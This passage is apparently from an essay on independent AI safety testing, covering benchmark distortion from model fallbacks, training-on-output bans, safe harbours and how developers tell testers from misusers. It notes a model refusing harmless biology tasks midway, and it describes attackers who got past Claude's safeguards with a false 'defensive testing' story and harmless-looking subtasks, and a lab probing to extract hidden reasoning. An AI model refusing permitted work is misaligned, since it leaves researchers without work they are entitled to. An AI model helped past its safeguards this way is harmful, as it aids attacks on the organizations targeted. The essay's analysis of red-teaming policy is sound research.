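| Fable 5, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Neither column shows what the unrestricted model can do. The first counts other models' work as Fable's, while the second counts a blocked question as one Fable couldn't answer. The choice between them moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on the science test but hardly changed the overall index. An overall average can therefore hide a severe distortion in the subjects safety researchers care about.

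When a fallback is visible, a tester can calculate how far off a score could be. In the Terminal-Bench test, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0% if it had failed all 23 on its own and 87.6% if it had solved them all, so its true score should lie between the two. With a hidden safeguard, the tester can't calculate this range because she doesn't know which tasks were affected.

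Even a disclosed fallback is easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find it. Artificial Analysis (2026) stated that its score of 64.9 for Fable 5 was obtained with Opus 4.8 as fallback, but readers who repeat only the number leave that out.

The rate of fallbacks also depends on the user. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Anthropic expected them in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas Artificial Analysis found them in about 8% of its tasks, mainly science questions. Both figures can be right, since sessions and tasks are different units and most customers presumably ask fewer science questions than a benchmark includes.

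LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model could refuse to continue biology tasks, including harmless ones, well after starting them. A tester then has to decide whether to count the unfinished analysis as a failure of ability, a refusal or neither.

A model's behaviour can also change from one month to the next while its name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* gives the new release 54.8% on the company's software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. The filter sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Someone repeating a June study in July could have mistaken this change for an error in the original.

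*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That seems right for the unrestricted model, but evaluators could still measure what customers received. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should offer guarantees about how a model behaves in use, as well as how they train it. Even a reliable record of every intervention would solve much of the problem for testers.

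### Safety research that trains on outputs

Bans on training with a model's outputs can block research even when researchers are allowed to prompt the model. A participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run red-teaming competitions, one of which produced more than two million interactions. Nobody could read them all, so projects of this size need software to identify harmful answers.

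A team could ask an existing commercial model to judge the answers, which requires no training, but it would have to send harmful text to a company that might flag the account. Another participant found that such judges could give the same prompt different scores on different occasions. The team could instead train its own judge on human-labelled examples. If those examples were Claude's answers, the team would need Anthropic's authorization. Training on an open-weight model's answers would avoid this, but the judge might then miss dangerous answers that Claude phrases differently.

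The bans can also affect automated red-teaming. Most interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. A team can automate the search by training a program to write prompts and rewarding it whenever the target model gives a harmful answer. If the target is Claude, the team is arguably using Claude's outputs to train an AI model, though the program could never compete with Claude. OpenAI's narrower clause probably wouldn't cover the program, because the program isn't a substitute for OpenAI's models, but the team would still need permission to get around OpenAI's safeguards.

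Developers do have a reason to restrict training on outputs. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts doubted this because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks. Even if the accusation is true, a narrower ban on training competing models would cover it. Anthropic could exempt small programs that detect harmful answers and still keep most of its protection. Nobody appears to have measured how many safety projects the broader ban has prevented.

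### The testing that goes ahead anyway

Researchers publish a lot of adversarial testing of commercial models despite the terms. *ADVERSA* describes attacks on live systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and states that none of these companies received notice before publication because the work had found no new technical vulnerability. A researcher who seriously feared a ban would be unlikely to publish this.

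*TukaBench* ran its jailbreak tests on eight closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Longpre and his co-authors also cite earlier work on flaws in image generators. So researchers do study dangerous behaviour in widely used products, as well as milder subjects and Llama.

Much of this work also comes from outside the companies. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched for people to interview, they found 107 relevant datasets and code collections. Universities produced 39 of them on their own and open-source communities another 15, so about half had no industry partner. Universities and companies made 34 together, and companies alone made 19.

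Usage policies have clearly not stopped independent red-teaming, and any serious loss is more likely to affect particular people, subjects or companies than the whole field. The published papers can't rule out such a loss, because nobody knows how many more papers there would be under better terms.

### Whose work is missing

Alvarado Garcia's team interviewed 22 people, all with a background in computer science and 15 of them doctoral students. They worked in eight countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. None had worked with an expert from another field on red-teaming a language model, although one said that only professionals can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. A published jailbreak study may therefore report that a model answered a dangerous question without establishing whether the answer would work.

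Besides established academics, the group included a high school student in China, and an undergraduate and an entrepreneur in India. People without a prestigious position can evidently do this work, but three examples don't show how many others tried or wanted to.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues, which found that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. Access to models, legal protection and affiliation with a recognized institution all affect who can carry out an evaluation that others take seriously. Someone outside a university is likely to lack all three, and may also be unable to pay for thousands of API requests. A legal safe harbour would remove only the legal obstacle, so it might do little for a nurse in Nairobi with no research budget, even if she could recognize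 dangerous medical advice in Swahili better than most computer scientists.

### How to measure the loss

A researcher could estimate the effect of protection by comparing two developers before and after only one of them changes its policy.

| Papers testing the model, per quarter | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that adds protection | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Comparable developer that does not | 20 | 23 | 3 |

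The second developer's increase of 3 stands for the growth that would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from 8 gives an estimated effect of 5 extra papers per quarter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Without the new protection, interest in both models would have grown by the same amount.
- Neither developer released an exciting new model, cut its prices or gave researchers free credits at the same time.
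- Researchers knew about the protection and had enough time to publish after it began.
- The protection did not draw researchers away from the comparison model.

If the last assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far too high. Suppose both models would have reached 25 papers without the change, and the protection led to one new paper and moved two others from the comparison model to the protected one. The counts would again be 28 and 23, and the estimate would still be 5, but only one paper would have been added overall. The researcher should therefore also check whether the combined total grew faster than expected.

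Another difficulty is that the counts are small. If papers appear independently and at random, the standard error of this estimate is the square root of 20 + 28 + 20 + 23, or about 9.5, so an effect of 5 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to about 2.5 would take roughly 15 quarters of data on each side of the change, or several pairs of developers over a shorter period. Counting flaw reports instead of papers might give larger numbers, but a new safe harbour could also encourage people to report flaws they had found earlier.

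Some real changes of policy could support such a study.

| Change | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model safety research in late January 2024 | Papers on OpenAI's and Google's models | The scope was unclear, and researchers may not have noticed |
| Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limit visible in June 2026 | Tests of AI development skills on Claude and a rival model | The hidden limit lasted only about two days |
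| Google stopped Antigravity violations from affecting a user's other Google services in December 2026 | Testing through Antigravity and through the consumer version of Gemini | Few safety researchers may use a coding tool for their tests |
| A company adopts HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, available since January 2026 | Companies that adopt it early and late | No large developer is known to have adopted it |

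OpenAI's change in 2024 is the best starting point because enough time has passed for papers to appear. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) traced how AI companies' bug bounty and disclosure policies changed over time, which could supply dates for many more comparisons. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would be less useful here because they get access that outsiders still lack.

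Counting papers would miss some of the losses, so a study should also record how serious the tested harm was, whether the researchers used disguised prompts, and which model version they tested. If a safe harbour led ten teams to switch from mild questions to dangerous ones, the number of papers would stay the same even though the testing had improved. To capture abandoned projects, ethics boards and university lawyers could keep an anonymous count of the AI studies they rejected or changed because of a developer's terms, before and after the developer adopts a safe harbour.

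## Whether a developer can tell a tester from a misuser

A promise to protect good-faith testing only works if someone can recognize good faith. The safe harbour mostly leaves that judgement until after the test, while vetted programmes make it beforehand. The safe harbour will therefore appeal more to people who think testers and misusers become easier to tell apart with time, and vetting to those who fear that the damage will already have happened.

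A developer can refuse a request without judging the person who sent it. If a chatbot declines to give self-harm methods, a tester and a person in distress get the same answer, and the tester has learned how the chatbot responds. The developer needs to judge the person only when it considers closing an account or loosening a safeguard.

### Scientists whose intent stayed unclear

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which the company banned accounts used for biological research. Three concerned viruses, including a project on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and two concerned toxins and venoms. Such work can lead to vaccines and painkillers, or help someone build a weapon. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and wrote that it did not assert "that they intended harm".

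Much of the suspicion came from the circumstances of the research. One grant application presented its authors as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Some users reached Claude through resellers or American servers that hid their location. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Some of this could be innocent. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide her location to use it, and researchers sometimes keep unpublished results vague.

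In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. That rule is easy to apply because Anthropic doesn't have to determine intent. But a safety researcher in an unsupported country would break it with her first prompt, whatever she was testing. A ban can also affect uninvolved users. One of the five accounts belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom had written the worrying grant application.

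Anthropic argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields. Openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because sophisticated ones hide their intent. Scientists may not know what their own work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

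That conclusion is reasonable, but vetting can't establish intent either. It can confirm where someone works and keep a record of what she does, which makes her easier to hold responsible. A rule that excluded everyone at institutions of states Anthropic considers adversarial would also mostly exclude people doing harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to those institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

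None of these scientists was testing Claude, so their cases are only indirect evidence about testers. But one of them had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic still drew no firm conclusion about what that person wanted. It would have less evidence of intent from 500 short prompts about self-harm. A mistaken suspicion can also seriously harm the person suspected. The full headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* includes the phrase "possible biological weapons development", which could do lasting damage to a named scientist's reputation.

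### Attackers who posed as testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

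The activity went on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. This description comes from the company itself and includes no technical details that would let outsiders check it.

The GTG-1002 case is good evidence against trusting a purpose typed into a prompt, but weaker evidence against vetting, because the operators gave their cover story to a model that couldn't check it. Anthropic would have asked them for company documents and background checks if they had applied for its Red Team Access.

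The same difficulty affects attempts to train models to respond to intent. The benchmark *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same underlying task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The model should help fully with the benign version and partly with the ambiguous one. This is a sensible way to treat honest users, but an attacker can also write the benign version.

Good-faith red-teamers also lie to models, since many jailbreaks consist of a false story. But a tester can deceive the model while telling the company who she is and what she plans to do. GTG-1002 could not have told Anthropic this without exposing itself. Registration can use this difference to separate testers from misusers if the company can check at least some of what testers tell it.

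### A million accounts

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if misusers are rare. In this invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers and 1,000 to testers. Its detector flags 90% of the misusers, half of the testers and 0.1% of everyone else. The last column assumes that 80% of testers have registered and that the developer automatically clears their flags because their prompts match the plans they filed.

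| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Flagged without registration | Flagged with registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Testers | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100 |
| Others | 998,900 | 0.1% | 999 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,589 | 1,189 |

Without registration, about 6% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers and 31% to testers. If the developer banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 17 innocent users for each misuser. That might be acceptable if the misusers were close to building a weapon, but not if they were writing insults.

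Registration cuts the number of flagged testers from 500 to 100, but it does little to help the developer find misusers. Their share of flagged accounts rises only to about 8%, because most false alarms come from ordinary users.

Registration becomes more useful once people review the flags. Suppose reviewers ban 95% of flagged misusers, 10% of flagged testers and 2% of other flagged users. The rate is higher for testers than for other users because a tester's prompts still look like misuse on a second reading, while reviewers can quickly clear someone like a novelist writing about a poisoning.

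| Banned after review | Without registration | With registration |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | about 86 | about 86 |
| Testers | 50 | 10 |
| Others | about 20 | about 20 |
| Misusers' share of all bans | 55% | 74% |

Registration reduces wrongful bans from about 70 to 30 without letting more misusers through, but only if misusers don't register. If ten registered under false pretences, they would make up about 1.2% of registered accounts, compared with 0.01% of all accounts. The developer should therefore keep monitoring registered testers and check flagged prompts against their plans, as Longpre and colleagues propose. The 200 unregistered testers would also need a fair hearing, because reviewers might start to treat not being registered as a sign of guilt.

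Published figures can't replace the invented ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but the total includes accounts banned for breaching the usage policy, the terms of service or the regional restrictions, and doesn't show how many belonged to testers.

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that in the second half of 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed. A blog post, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, cites company figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, or about 3%. These low rates could mean that most of the bans were correct, or that Anthropic is reluctant to reverse its decisions. Most banned users apparently never appeal, so the reversals can't show how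 many bans were mistaken.

Reviewers can also no longer rely on technical skill, a cue they might once have used. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk users. The difference was in orchestration, meaning how they coordinated the work. A large automated evaluation also involves a good deal of coordination, so testers could look like high-risk users by this measure.

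A developer's mistakes do less harm if it responds more mildly to suspected misuse. OpenAI warned developers that its automated systems could mistake legitimate security work for misuse and reroute the requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Rerouting does much less damage than a ban like log4j's, although it can spoil a measurement if the tester doesn't notice.

### What a developer can check beforehand

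Before a test, a developer can check a person's identity, institution and plan. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, according to its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*. That factor measures usefulness rather than honesty, so a sincere hobbyist with no customers and no record of finding flaws could still do badly on it.

Some misusers have respectable credentials. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a school of computer engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group looked for unknown flaws in security products and confirmed them in its own laboratory, as legitimate researchers do, but it also tried to break into government networks. A check of affiliations might not have raised any concern apart from the group's location.

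Criminals can also steal a trusted person's access. In another case in the same report, a group took login keys from an AI vendor's evaluation system and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A different attacker used stolen keys for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. Approved testers are attractive targets for this kind of theft, and a developer that detects the misuse may at first suspect the tester. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the company's additional checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

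Honest applicants bear most of the burden of advance checks, through paperwork, delay and rejection. A written plan can also restrict the research. If a team finds in its second week that a safeguard fails in Welsh, it needs to follow that up, even if it told the developer it would test only English.

Authorization is easier to check than intent. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse includes activity that lacks proper authorization, so a security tester can show authorization with a letter from the network's owner. This doesn't help someone who tests the AI model itself, since only the developer could write that letter.

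### What a developer can learn afterwards

A developer can sometimes tell a misuser from a tester by their later conduct, even when their prompts look alike. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed. A university could have run much the same experiment to test how well the reasoning was protected. But the laboratory kept the successful techniques to itself and used them to copy Claude's reasoning on a larger scale, with the aim of training its own model.

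Disclosing a flaw is useful evidence of good faith, but criminals can report flaws too. One extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and blackmailed. A developer should therefore consider everything it knows about a person's conduct and not treat one promptly reported flaw as proof of good faith.

A developer often sees only part of what a user does. In its account of propaganda campaigns, Anthropic writes that it can't see an operation once the material leaves its platform. Similarly, a developer has a tester's prompts and the model's answers, but it can't see whether the tester kept the answers in a locked folder or passed them to a friend. A tester can protect herself by keeping dated notes, a written protocol and copies of her reports.

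Judging a tester by the harm caused can be unfair. A careful researcher might publish a failure rate that prompts a criminal to look for the same flaw, while a careless one might leak a working jailbreak that nobody uses. It is better to ask whether the tester took reasonable precautions, and to treat actual harm as a reason to investigate.

Judging afterwards also takes time, because someone at the developer has to read long records and hear the tester's side. If the developer mistakes an honest researcher for a misuser, she loses her protection after she has done the work. A misuser who escapes detection has already had the model's help.

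### When a later judgement comes too late

The case for judging afterwards weakens as more can go wrong before the judgement, and it is weakest when the harm is fast, severe or impossible to reverse.

| What someone might obtain | Is a later judgement soon enough? |
|---|---|
| Biased answers or bad medical advice | Usually, if the answers stay with the research team |
| Copies of film stills | Usually, since money can compensate for most of the loss |
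| Self-harm instructions | Usually for a research team, but not for a person in crisis |
| The model's hidden reasoning, for training a rival | Only if the developer notices before the copying reaches a large scale |
| Working tools for breaking into computers | Often not |
| Sexual images of children | No, because making them is already harmful |
| Usable instructions for a biological weapon | No |

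Computer attacks can be over before anyone reads the records. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. In another, they used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have come too late for these victims, though it would have protected future ones.

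Vetting doesn't have to cover all security research. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 security tasks, divides each task into explaining a flaw, showing that it is real with a minimal example (a proof of concept), and writing an exploit. A developer could allow explanations without prior approval and review users' conduct afterwards, but require approval before helping with exploits. Deciding which rule should apply to proofs of concept is harder, partly because programmers often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" to mean the same thing.

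In biology, a developer may never be able to judge afterwards whether a user was a tester or a misuser. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of one of the viruses in its cases would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak. A ban also does not erase what the user has already learned, and it may not keep the user away. The operator of a platform that served some of the virologists regained access within days of Anthropic's bans.

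The university team with 500 prompts about self-harm presents a much smaller risk. Its members can store the answers securely, and the developer can leave its safeguards on throughout the study. If one member were dishonest, the developer could close that person's account, and the member would have obtained only answers that the public chatbot already gave to anyone who phrased the question the same way.
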